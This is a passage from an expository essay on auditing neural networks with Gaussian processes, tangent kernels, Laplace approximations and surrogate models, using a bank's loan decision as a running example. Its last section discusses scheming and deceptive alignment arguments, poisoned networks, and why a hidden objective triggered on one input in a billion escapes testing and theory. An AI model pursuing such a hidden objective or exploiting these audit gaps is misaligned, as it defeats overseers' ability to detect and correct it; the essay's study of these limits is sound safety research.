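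They also tested five language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The five differed only in their training seeds. The task was to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something, and all five were at least 98.9 percent accurate. With a threshold of 95 percent, some of the circuits had two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and others had three. These counts do not measure how different the mechanisms are, because a small change in a component's effect can push a circuit across the threshold. One model's circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training.

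### Whether one network has a unique explanation

Even for a single network with known weights, researchers may find several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is.

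Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR correctly with everything else removed. For each circuit, they then searched for ways to read its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found 536 on average. They also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 different placements.

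As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, possibly because this left fewer spare neurons, but did not make the explanation unique.

The network's computation is still determinate, because the weights fix every activation for every input. The ambiguity comes from the criteria for a good explanation. The first criterion is lenient, since a part that can compute XOR on its own need not be the part the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must also account for the components it leaves out. They add that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments, and that results from such small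 networks may not carry over to language models. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

Another response is to accept several explanations, provided that each predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. That may be enough for Ms A if she only wants to know how to get the loan. It is not enough for a regulator who asks whether the network computes a stand-in for the postcode, if only some of the valid explanations include that step.

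Some claims about a mechanism do not require it to be unique. In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He, Wu and colleagues used interventions to certify 220 of 223 claims about circuits. A typical claim was that at least one set of a given size, such as three components, carries the answer. Such a claim remains true if another set also does. An auditor can therefore establish that a mechanism exists in a model without showing that it is the only valid description.

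### Training compared with random sampling

One line of research seems to bring Gaussian processes closer to individual trained networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of training, uses a small random batch of the data at each step. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) estimates how often SGD arrives at a particular function that fits the training data. It compares this with the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random and keeping only networks that fit the data. The paper uses Gaussian processes to estimate this second probability.

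The two probabilities were strongly correlated across various architectures and datasets. Random sampling also strongly favoured simple functions with low error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the probability under random sampling is the main influence on which functions SGD finds, while settings such as batch size and learning rate have secondary effects. An earlier study, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), had found promising evidence for the same idea, but also signs that SGD sometimes departs from random sampling.

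If this reading is correct, networks generalise well in large part because of how weights relate to functions, and SGD adds comparatively little. The bank could then reasonably use a Gaussian process to estimate roughly how often its training procedure leads to a particular pattern of decisions. The correlation does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate for any given function, especially a rare one.

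The comparison covers only functions, because each probability is a total over all the weights that compute the function. Suppose two training methods both learn |x| in 30 percent of runs, one always with network A and the other always with the corrected network B. The function has the same probability under both methods, but they never produce the same circuit for it.

Close agreement between the two probabilities also would not show that SGD and random sampling produce the same features. This is because hidden layers keep their prior distribution in the Gaussian-process limit, but they changed greatly in Aitchison's trained image network.

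## Gaussian processes computed from one trained model

The Gaussian-process limit is computed from an architecture and a distribution of weights, so it is the same for every network in the ensemble. Other kernels and Gaussian processes use the weights or outputs of one trained model. An auditor can compute these for the bank's own network, and they will generally differ for a network with a different seed.

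| Construction | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process limit | Architecture, σ and weight variances | A distribution over functions for the whole ensemble |
| Empirical NTK | One model's weights and a set of inputs | A similarity between inputs, and patterns over them |
| Linearised Laplace approximation | One model's weights, its training data and a prior | The model's own predictions, with error bars |
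| Fitted surrogate | One model's outputs on many inputs | A Gaussian process that imitates these outputs |
| Path kernel | All the weights one model passed through in training, and the training data | The model's score as a sum over training cases |

### The empirical NTK

The empirical NTK is the tangent kernel of one finite network, computed from its actual weights W:

T(x, x′) = Σ_m (∂f(x)/∂W_m) (∂f(x′)/∂W_m)

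Here m runs over all the weights. As before, the kernel measures how a small training step on one input changes the score on another.

An auditor who computes the kernel from the initial weights can use it to predict the result of training. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make one wide enough network compute the posterior mean of a chosen Gaussian process. The method adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from the initial weights, and this penalty acts like noise in the outcomes. It also shifts the network so that a chosen mean function replaces its random initial function. In the earlier example with one past record, networks 1 and 2 gave the new applicant 2.0 and 0.6. With this method and a prior mean of zero, both would give 1.2 without noise, or 1.09 with a noise variance of 0.1. The method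 requires a network that stays close to its first-order approximation throughout training.

If the auditor uses the trained weights, the kernel describes the finished model, but it depends on more than the model's function. Network A and the corrected network B of the previous section both compute |x|, so no number of queries could tell them apart. Yet with every weight and bias counted, including those equal to zero, the kernel between the inputs 3 and −3 is 1 for network A and 84 for network B. The values differ because one neuron in B is active for both inputs, while in A different neurons handle the two inputs and only the output bias affects both.

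The kernel also depends on details that don't affect the mechanism. If the incoming weight of A's first neuron is multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, the network still computes |x| by the same steps, but the kernel of the input 3 with itself rises from 20 to about 901. Two networks with different kernels may therefore work in the same way.

The main obstacle is the size of the gradients, which fill a table of N × P × C numbers for N inputs, P weights and C outputs. Lin calculates that 1,000 inputs, 100 million weights and 100 outputs would need 40,000 gigabytes. Lin avoids storing the table by using Lanczos iteration, which finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors. Each eigenvector contains one number for each input, so the auditor can compare it with any known property of those inputs.

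### What the eigenvectors match

Lin hypothesizes that the leading eigenvectors correspond to features the model has learned. Tangent-kernel theory does not imply this, because these models' weights move far from their initial values during training. Lin therefore presents the hypothesis as an empirical conjecture and tests it first on networks whose algorithm is known.

One of them is the network with a single hidden layer that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Its neurons square their summed inputs. Its eigenvalues drop sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors and again after the next 56. The 14 frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, give 28 waves in each of a, b, a + b and a − b, so each block of 56 is the right size for two of these families. Lin measured the overlap between blocks and families on a scale where 28 is perfect. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and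 the second scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. The first block also contained the waves in b, and the second those in a − b. Random directions scored about 1.8, close to the 1.9 expected by chance among the 841 possible pairs.

The first block's alignment exists before training, so it is not evidence of learning. The network receives a and b each as a list of zeros with a single one. The first layer's share of the kernel contains the factor x · x′, which is zero unless two pairs have the same a or the same b. In an untrained network, the rest of this share is about the same for every value of a and b, and the eigenvectors of such a regular pattern are waves. The second block's alignment with a + b was small at the start of training and rose fastest around when the network began to answer new pairs correctly.

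The second score shows that the kernel separates a + b and a − b from everything else, but even this score does not show that waves are the right description. Because a has only 29 values, the 28 waves can be combined into any function of a whose average is zero, and the same goes for a + b. The score depends only on what the waves span, so 28 step functions that span the same functions would have scored just as well. The separation of a − b is informative because the correct answer does not depend on a − b. When a neuron squares a sum of waves in a and b, it produces waves in both a + b and a − b. The waves in a − b largely cancel on the way to the output, so the eigenvectors pick up an intermediate product that is barely visible in the answers.

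The transformer that used only frequencies 1 and 12 is a stricter test because these frequencies account for only 4 of the 28 waves. Lin computed a separate kernel for each weight matrix because the largest would otherwise have dominated the rest. In three of the matrices, the five leading eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.90 out of 4 with the waves in a and b at these two frequencies. Other groups of eigenvectors in the last two matrices scored between 3.92 and 3.97, while random directions scored at most 0.16.

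For the output matrix, however, Lin's formulas show that the kernel is just the inner product of the activations entering that matrix. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of those activations, computed without subtracting the mean, so an auditor could find the same patterns with standard principal component analysis. The kernel can add information in earlier layers, where it also depends on how later layers use the activations.

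Lin made that comparison on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 passages from a collection of simple children's stories. At each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed 25 eigenvectors of the kernel and 25 principal components of the activations. For each of 14 grammatical properties, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best eigenvector and the best principal component, and the other half to score them. The score is the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance.

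| Property of the next word | Best eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors scored higher than the principal components on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person, and by 0.034 on average over all 14. The properties describe the word that the model predicts next, and the kernel consists of gradients of the model's output, so a high score may reflect the output rather than an intermediate step that led to it. Lin acknowledges that all these results are correlations and that no experiment has yet changed a model's behaviour by acting on one of the eigenvectors.

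### Error bars around one solution

The Laplace approximation for networks goes back to work by David MacKay in the early 1990s, according to *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025). It treats the trained weights as the peak of a posterior distribution. Where the training loss rises steeply as the weights move away from the peak, the data determine the weights well. Where it is nearly flat, they do not. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the usual formulas. The posterior becomes a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance

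Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹

where H is the curvature of the loss and λ is the prior precision, which sets how tightly the prior confines the weights. The linearised version also replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the trained weights. If g(x) is the gradient of the score on x, written as a row, the output is then Gaussian with

mean(x) = f(x)

variance(x) = g(x) Σ g(x)ᵀ

The result is a Gaussian process around one solution. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) is an early paper on this connection. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that extends it, aims to obtain the Gaussian process directly from the algorithm for Bayesian training. *laplax* (2025), a paper about software for the method, credits the closed-form prediction to a 2021 paper by Immer and colleagues. It also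 notes that the linearised version gives a valid covariance at any weights, given a suitable penalty in the loss. This is useful because training rarely stops exactly at a peak of the posterior.

For squared error, with the usual approximation of H by gradients, this variance equals the one in the second formula for Gaussian-process regression, with T(x, x′)/λ as the kernel. Suppose T is 1 for a past record with itself and for a new applicant with itself, T is 0.6 between the two, and the noise variance is 0.1. The standard deviation of the applicant's score is then 0.82 with λ = 1 and 0.43 with λ = 4. The score itself is the same in both cases because λ sets only the scale of the uncertainty, as *σTransfer* (2026) notes. An auditor who compares the error bars of two models should first check that both used the same λ.

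The error bars help the bank decide when to rely on the model. It could send an application to a human reviewer if the past records leave the score poorly determined. The variance describes how much the score would differ under other weights near this solution that the bank could have ended up with. The deployed model's score is not uncertain, since anyone can get it by running the model. Because the mean is the model's own output, the approximation adds no information about what the model decides or why.

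The approximation is also only local. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) notes that the approximation is Gaussian because it cuts off an expansion after the quadratic term, while the true posterior may have many separate peaks. Training with another seed may lead to another of these peaks, which the error bars don't account for. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the linear approximation can be poor for inputs far from the training data, where a reviewer would most want reliable error bars.

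The size of Σ is a further limit, because it has one entry for each pair of weights. For the bank's network of 12,301 weights, that is about 151 million entries, which is manageable. For a model with 100 million weights, it is 10¹⁶. Most practical versions therefore cover only the last layer, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). For the bank, this would reduce Σ to a 101 by 101 table, but it would treat the hidden layers as if they were known exactly. The error bars would then omit any uncertainty about whether the network had learned the right features.

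The same review lists both the linearised Laplace approximation and the infinite-width limit as ways to obtain a prediction and its uncertainty from a formula, but only the Laplace approximation starts from a trained model.

### Surrogates fitted to a model's outputs

Fitting a surrogate requires only the model's outputs. Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray (2023), in *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, fit a Gaussian process to each output of a trained network. The kernel uses a neural network to map each input to a point in a new space, and measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their points. Training adjusts this map until the posterior mean of the Gaussian process matches the original network's output. To explain a decision, the method shows the ten training examples closest to the input in the new space.

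Akbarnejad and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with the network on blends of two random training images. Comparing them on the training images themselves would not have been a real test, because the Gaussian process stores these images and their outputs. The loss divides each squared difference between the two models' outputs by the variance of the Gaussian process, so a mismatch counts for less on inputs unlike any stored image.

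They applied the method to ordinary image classifiers with one wide layer near the end. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and medical images, the surrogate's outputs on new images correlated almost perfectly with the networks' outputs. The correlation was lower on a dataset of only about 2,000 pictures of dogs and wolves. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, they could not get the two to match after two to three days of computing. A high correlation is also a weaker result than agreement, because the correlation would still be perfect if all the surrogate's scores were twice as large as the model's.

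Many of the explanations look sensible. For example, the ten images nearest to a close-up of a horse's head are also close-ups of horses' heads. In the 2021 preprint of GPEX, Akbarnejad and colleagues concluded from such neighbours that the network had labelled the images for a correct reason. The neighbours do not support that conclusion, because the kernel that selected them had no access to the network's internal computations.

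An extreme case makes the gap plain. Let g(x) be the score of any model at all, and give the surrogate the kernel

k(x, x′) = g(x) g(x′)

The surrogate's posterior mean is g(x) multiplied by S/(S + s²), where S is the sum of the squared scores of the stored cases and s² is the noise variance. If S is 100 and s² is 0.1, the surrogate reproduces 99.9 percent of every score, for every possible input. The cases closest to Ms A in this kernel's space are the past applicants whose scores are nearest to hers. One of them may have scored low because of debt and another because of a missing form. The surrogate is therefore nearly perfect at reproducing scores, but its explanation contains only the score it was supposed to explain. The kernels of GPEX are richer than this, but a good match with the outputs cannot show how much richer.

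In *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022) instead use a Gaussian process to describe what networks with the same architecture and training procedure have in common, such as a tendency to learn slow variations in the data before fast ones. They fit one kernel jointly to the predictions of many such networks.

They also used it to predict how much worse networks do on new data than on training data. For each input column, they compared how quickly the networks' predictions and the true outcomes varied. Across 17 datasets, the more closely the two profiles agreed, the less accuracy the networks tended to lose on new data, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.87. In a second experiment, which compared 32 network designs within each dataset, the relation held on five of seven datasets. This could help the bank choose an architecture, but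 it is a base rate in the sense used earlier, and Ms A's refusal came from one network.

### Decisions as sums over training cases

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from the actual training of one model. The training equation gives the rate at which the score on x changes at every moment. If T_t is the empirical NTK at time t and f_t is the function at that time, adding up all the changes gives

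f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ_i ∫ (y_i − f_t(x_i)) T_t(x, x_i) dt

The formula is exact for very small steps and squared error, at any width, even if the kernel changes. Like the ledger in the first section, it has one entry for each past applicant, but these entries describe the bank's own network.

To bring the formula closer to an ordinary kernel method, Domingos defines the *path kernel* as the integral of T_t over training. Each entry is then the path kernel between x and x_i, multiplied by a coefficient a_i, which is an average of the errors on x_i during training. In a remark after the proof, Domingos points out that these coefficients depend on the new input x, unlike those in ordinary kernel methods.

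For example, suppose training lasts two units of time, and the error on one past record is 1 in the first unit and 0.2 in the second.

| | Kernel with the record, first unit | Kernel with the record, second unit | Path kernel | Coefficient | Entry in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Mr B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.84 | 2.1 |

Both applicants are equally similar to the record under the path kernel, but the record raised Mr B's score by more than twice as much as the other applicant's, because Mr B resembled it while its error was still large. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find such coefficients difficult to interpret and prefer the integral itself. They observe that only the rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), whether models of this form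 count as kernel machines is still under discussion.

Domingos concludes from the theorem that networks become much easier to interpret, because their weights are a superposition of the training examples. He also concludes that deep learning may not discover new representations, because it relies on the gradients of a function chosen in advance. The second conclusion overlooks how training affects T_t. The architecture is fixed in advance, but training changes the weights, and the gradients change with them. In small experiments, Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, observed the kernel evolve until it grouped inputs by class. The formula therefore includes learned features through T_t, but doesn't list them separately.

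Real training takes steps of finite size on random batches of data. Courtois and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for finite steps, with a remainder of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the remainder. For random batches, Domingos suggests counting a record only at the steps whose batch included it. This still describes one model, but the auditor needs the order of the batches and the weights at every step. Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to common optimisers, including Adam, for smooth σ. Their result gives the expected output over random batches, so it again describes a population of training runs, even if they all start from the same weights.

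Even in an exact ledger, a past record's entry can differ from how much the score would change if the bank deleted that record and trained again. Suppose the bank's data contain two copies of a record with outcome 1, and a new application is identical to it. Training raises the new application's score from 0 to 1, and each copy contributes 0.5. If the bank deletes one copy and trains again, the other contributes the whole amount and the score is still 1. The original entry of 0.5 is still a correct record of how much the errors on that copy moved the score in the first training run.

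### Tests against retraining and known errors

To find out what a record contributed in the second sense, the bank has to train again without it. Li and colleagues did so to test their surrogates. They trained ten networks on a curve with one input, removed training points one at a time, trained again, and measured how much the prediction at the missing point changed. A Gaussian process needs no retraining for this, because a formula gives its prediction without any one case:

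prediction without case i = y_i − [K⁻¹y]_i / [K⁻¹]_ii

Li and colleagues ranked the points by how improbable each outcome was under the surrogate with that point left out. The rank correlation with the actual changes was between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on a small constant they added to the kernel for numerical stability. If the two measures are related as in a two-dimensional Gaussian, the ranking places the more influential of two random points higher about 69 to 75 percent of the time. That is useful for a first search through the data, but too unreliable to tell Ms A which past applicant led to her being refused the loan. The largest errors were at the left edge of the data, where the surrogate overestimated the influence of a point.

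Akbarnejad and colleagues trained a classifier on the cars and horses from CIFAR-10 after deliberately mislabeling 45 percent of the training images. For each test image that the classifier got wrong, a simulated user checked the label of the training image that an explanation method ranked closest, and corrected it if it was wrong. With GPEX as the explanation method, a retrained classifier reached nearly 90 percent accuracy after the user had inspected about 4,000 images. With two older methods, this took about 7,000. One of them, the influence function, estimates how the trained weights would shift if one training example counted slightly less. It found the wrong labels faster than GPEX, but correcting them raised accuracy more slowly.

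The known truth in this experiment concerns the labels, so it confirms that the neighbours help to clean a dataset, but not whether the classifier used the similarities that GPEX displays. Retraining has a related limitation because it produces another model. Omitting a single record can change many decisions, as it did for the German credit networks in the first section. The effect of deleting a record therefore describes the training procedure rather than the mechanism of the deployed network.

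### Interventions that test a reason

Akbarnejad and colleagues offer one explanation specific enough to test. For a picture of a dog, their method highlighted collars, a baby and a human finger, and they concluded that the classifier recognised dogs partly by the indoor scenes in which people photograph them. The surrogate can suggest what to test, but an auditor has to run the test on the classifier itself. The auditor can paint over the collar and check whether the score for "dog" falls more than it does after painting over an equal area of fur. If it does, the classifier's output depends on the collar.

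Showing that the classifier represents collars, and decides by means of that representation, takes a further step. The auditor first looks for a direction in a hidden layer that distinguishes pictures with and without collars. Two changes then test it:

1. Leave the picture as it is, but set the activation along this direction to its value for the same picture without the collar. The score should fall about as far as it did after the painting.
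2. Paint over the collar, but hold the activation along this direction at its original value. The score should stay near its original level.

If both predictions hold, and equally large changes along random directions have little effect, the collar affects the decision through that direction. If the first prediction fails, the direction may only encode that a collar is present, without affecting the decision. If only the second fails, the collar also affects the decision in some other way.

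A test of an explanation should change only the part of the layer that the explanation is about. Suppose that, according to GPEX, the bank's network refused Ms A because she resembles a past applicant with too much debt. Replacing all her activations in one layer with his would not test this, because in a feed-forward network her score would become his, which was already similar to hers. An informative test replaces only her value along the direction for debt with that of an applicant with little debt, and checks whether her score rises.

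Lin's eigenvectors allow an equally clear test. In the modular addition network, the waves in a + b encode the answer, while those in a − b mostly cancel before the output. Removing the a + b waves from the hidden layer should reduce accuracy to chance, and removing the a − b waves should barely affect it, even though both families have prominent eigenvectors. Nanda and colleagues tested their own account of modular addition this way.

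## Hidden objectives and rare behaviour

An auditor can test a suspicion about a model by intervening on its activations. But a model with a hidden objective can pass every ordinary test, so the auditor may have no reason to suspect it. The auditor could also estimate how often training produces such models. If training roughly samples functions from a known distribution, that frequency should follow from the distribution.

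### From a prior to a probability

Take all the functions that fit the bank's training data and divide them into ordinary ones and ones with a hidden objective. Let p be the probability that random initial weights compute one of the ordinary functions, and h the probability that they compute one with a hidden objective. If training amounts to drawing weights at random until a network fits the data, the probability that the trained model has a hidden objective is

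h / (h + p)

Both p and h are tiny because random weights hardly ever fit the data, but the fraction of trained models with a hidden objective depends only on their ratio. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and h is 10⁻¹⁰⁰³, about one trained model in a thousand has a hidden objective. More data change the ratio only if they include a case that rules out a larger share of one kind of model than of the other. Ordinary cases do not do this, because a hidden objective does not show in them.

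The correlation that Mingard and colleagues found between the results of SGD and random sampling partly supports the main premise. But Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the exact version is probably false for real networks. Even if the loss is a simple bowl, gradient descent concentrates networks along the steep directions faster than Bayesian sampling would. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to its prior probability, whatever happens inside the region. This weaker version would be enough for the argument if models with hidden objectives occupied separate regions.

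A Gaussian process could supply the prior for very wide networks, but it assigns probabilities to outputs, so it can't directly assign one to the claim that a network has a hidden objective. In the bank example, the auditor could replace that claim with a definite rule about outputs, such as the earlier one about an odd combination of entries. Nobody can write down the corresponding inputs and outputs for a language model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control.

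### Counting goals

Much of the debate about such models concerns *scheming*, which means behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. One candidate wants to help, another wants only to keep the child happy, and a third wants the company for himself. The first and the third may behave identically until one of them has the job. Training likewise cannot distinguish between models that behave identically, so which one it produces depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

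Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes what he calls the strict counting argument. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or promoting happiness, because good behaviour in training would serve any of them. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, training should select a schemer.

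Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He concedes that this is not especially principled. To illustrate the weakness of the strict version, he points out that a town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may prefer Mexican food. The general form of the argument in the May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* likewise applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

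Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. In their example, a network learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on the remaining pairs. By the counting argument, training should almost never produce a network that can add, but trained networks do generalise to new pairs.

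Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities, and Belrose and Pope see no way of dividing goals that would justify using it. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

The parody works against any argument that treats every function or every goal as equally likely. In the discussion below the essay, several replies defend counting programs or parameter settings instead. A simple function corresponds to many more parameter settings than a complicated one, so this count predicts that networks generalise. It is also the random-sampling prior of the previous pages, with h and p as the two totals. One critic in the discussion asks what counting still contributes once the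 possibilities are not equally likely. It contributes very little, because the conclusion then depends on the probabilities, which neither Carlsmith nor Belrose and Pope calculate.

Success at addition shows that training favours some property that overfitted functions lack. A schemer may well have that property too, because it also gives good answers to new, ordinary questions. Success at addition therefore does not settle whether training disfavours schemers.

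### Simplicity and the path of training

The simplicity argument is meant to supply the missing weights. If training favours simple models, schemers have an advantage, because a schemer can have any goal, including a simple one. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters a model uses. His main reason to expect a bias towards simplicity is that a model can use the parameters it saves to get more reward.

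He doubts that the effect is large. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 percent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the model's capacity. Every capable model also needs to understand what its developers want, so pursuing it requires only enough extra capacity to connect that existing concept to the model's motivation.

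On the random-sampling view, the first of these points is weak, because the odds depend on the absolute difference in complexity, not on the difference as a share of the model's total complexity. If each additional bit of description halves the prior probability, saving ten bits makes a model about a thousand times as probable, however large it is. The second point is better, because it reduces the absolute difference. The remaining difference could favour either side. Belrose and Pope argue that scheming needs long chains of reasoning and a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, and that networks are biased against both.

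Hubinger makes the most direct use of random sampling among these authors. He distinguishes two ways training might work. With low path dependence, similar training runs end in essentially the same simple solution, and one can compare models by how simple and how fast they are. He cites Mingard and colleagues as evidence for this case. With high path dependence, the result depends on what the network happens to learn first. Here Hubinger compares the steps that lead to each kind of model and how much each step improves performance, without using a prior over random weights. He argues that a short step leads to a schemer, because if a model understands its training, turning its existing short-term goals into long-term ones gives it a reason to behave well.

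Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible. He also cited networks that memorise arithmetic problems for a long time and then converge on an exact algorithm. The modular addition networks described earlier complicate this example, because the training path had little effect on their answers but a large effect on their mechanism, which is the relevant part for a hidden objective.

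| Argument | What it compares | Role of random-sampling results |
|---|---|---|
| Strict counting (Carlsmith) | Number of possible goals | None |
| Hazy counting (Carlsmith) | Number of ways to become a schemer | None |
| Simplicity (Carlsmith) | Parameters needed for each kind of model | Could support the assumed bias |
| Low path dependence (Hubinger) | Simplicity and speed of the final model | Support the premise that the path matters little |
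| High path dependence (Hubinger) | Steps of training and their rewards | None |
| Overfitting parody (Belrose and Pope) | Number of functions | None; it rests on how trained networks generalise |

Gaussian processes are relevant to this debate only through Mingard and colleagues' estimates, which concern whether training resembles sampling and don't include the share of schemers.

Path dependence also affects when an auditor should examine a model. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* points out that if path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is likely to remain valid for the final model. If it is low, later training may replace whatever the auditor examined, but reasoning from a prior becomes more reliable. The post leaves open which case is closer to the truth, and a reader's comment on it suggests that the answer depends on the training method.

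### What a base rate would require

Scherlis and Belrose have tried to measure such probabilities for actual networks. They start from the trained weights, move in a random direction until the outputs have changed by a set amount, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions to work out the size of the region in which the model behaves almost the same, then calculate the probability that random initial weights fall in that region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, this probability is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

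The ratio of h to p is very hard to estimate when the numbers are this size. If models with hidden objectives were a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones, the estimate would have to detect a difference of 3 between two exponents of around 360 million. The basic method typically gives a result too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it considerably by sampling more often in directions where the outputs change slowly, but they do not know how close the improved estimates are to the true values. The estimate also covers only the region around one set of weights, while h and p include every region whose weights give a function of the right kind.

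The method did detect one kind of bad behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. By the end of training, these "poisoned" networks occupied smaller regions than ordinary ones, even when measured on training images, where the two kinds behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming.

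Poisoning is a favourable case, however, because it worsens a model's answers to new images in general. A rule that applies to one input in a billion would hardly ever affect the measured outputs. Weights used only for this rule could then change without moving the model out of the region, so the region need not be smaller than an ordinary model's.

Suppose someone nevertheless arrived at a base rate of one model in a thousand. It would be a useful starting point. If an audit catches half of all hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability to about one in two thousand. To apply the figure to the bank's model, the auditor would have to assume that

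- there is a definite rule for which functions or weights count as having a hidden objective;
- training follows the prior closely even for rare kinds of model;
- the calculated weight of these models is accurate;
- the bank's model is a random draw from the resulting population.

### One input in a billion

A calculation shows that the Gaussian process alone, without a base rate for hidden objectives, cannot rule out hidden extreme behaviour in a wide network. This is true even though a wide network is close to a function generated by the process, and such functions rarely do anything extreme at a given input.

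Suppose someone alters every network in an ensemble so that its score changes by 10 units on one input in a billion and nowhere else. Scores typically have a standard deviation of 1, so this is a change of ten standard deviations. The mean squared change over all inputs is only 10² × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻⁷. The Wasserstein distance between the original and altered ensembles is therefore at most the square root of that, about 0.0003.

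The guaranteed error at finite width is larger than that. *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* (2021) gives bounds for whole functions, and these bounds depend on both the width and the number of input columns. If the bound were exactly one over the square root of the width, it would be 0.03 at width 1,000, a hundred times the effect of the alteration, and the width would have to exceed 10 million for the bound to fall below 0.0003. If the bound were one over the width, a width of about 3,200 would be enough, but the effect of a change on one input in a trillion would still be smaller than the bound.

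Ordinary testing is unlikely to find behaviour this rare. If one in a billion inputs is affected, a million random tests have a probability of about 0.001 of including one. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the auditor would need about 3 billion random tests without a failure. A model that handles 10 million requests a day would receive an affected input about once every hundred days, and someone who knows which inputs are affected could use one on the first attempt.

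| Alteration of 10 units | Root-mean-square change over the ensemble | Chance that a million tests of an altered network reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Every network, one input in a billion | 0.0003 | 0.1% |
| Every network, one input in a trillion | 0.00001 | 0.0001% |
| One network in a million, one input in a billion | 0.0000003 | 0.1% |
| A single network, one input in a billion | 0 | 0.1% |

The last row has a zero because the distribution of random weights is continuous, so any single network has probability zero. Altering one network therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, and no theorem about the distribution can reveal the alteration, even if the bank deploys that network.

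A stricter measure of distance helps only in part. Wiederhold and colleagues bound the largest gap at any input, for networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial σ. If every network had a change of 10 units, this measure would detect it, however few inputs it affected. But if only one network in a million has the change, the root-mean-square of the largest gap is 0.01, which is again below 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, for a width of 1,000.

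The theorems fix the inputs before the network is drawn at random, and that order matters here too. Suppose every network misbehaves on its own randomly placed billionth of the inputs. For any input the auditor fixes in advance, all but one in a billion networks behave normally. But every network misbehaves on some inputs, and a person who has seen the weights may know which ones. The theorems do not cover an input chosen using that knowledge.

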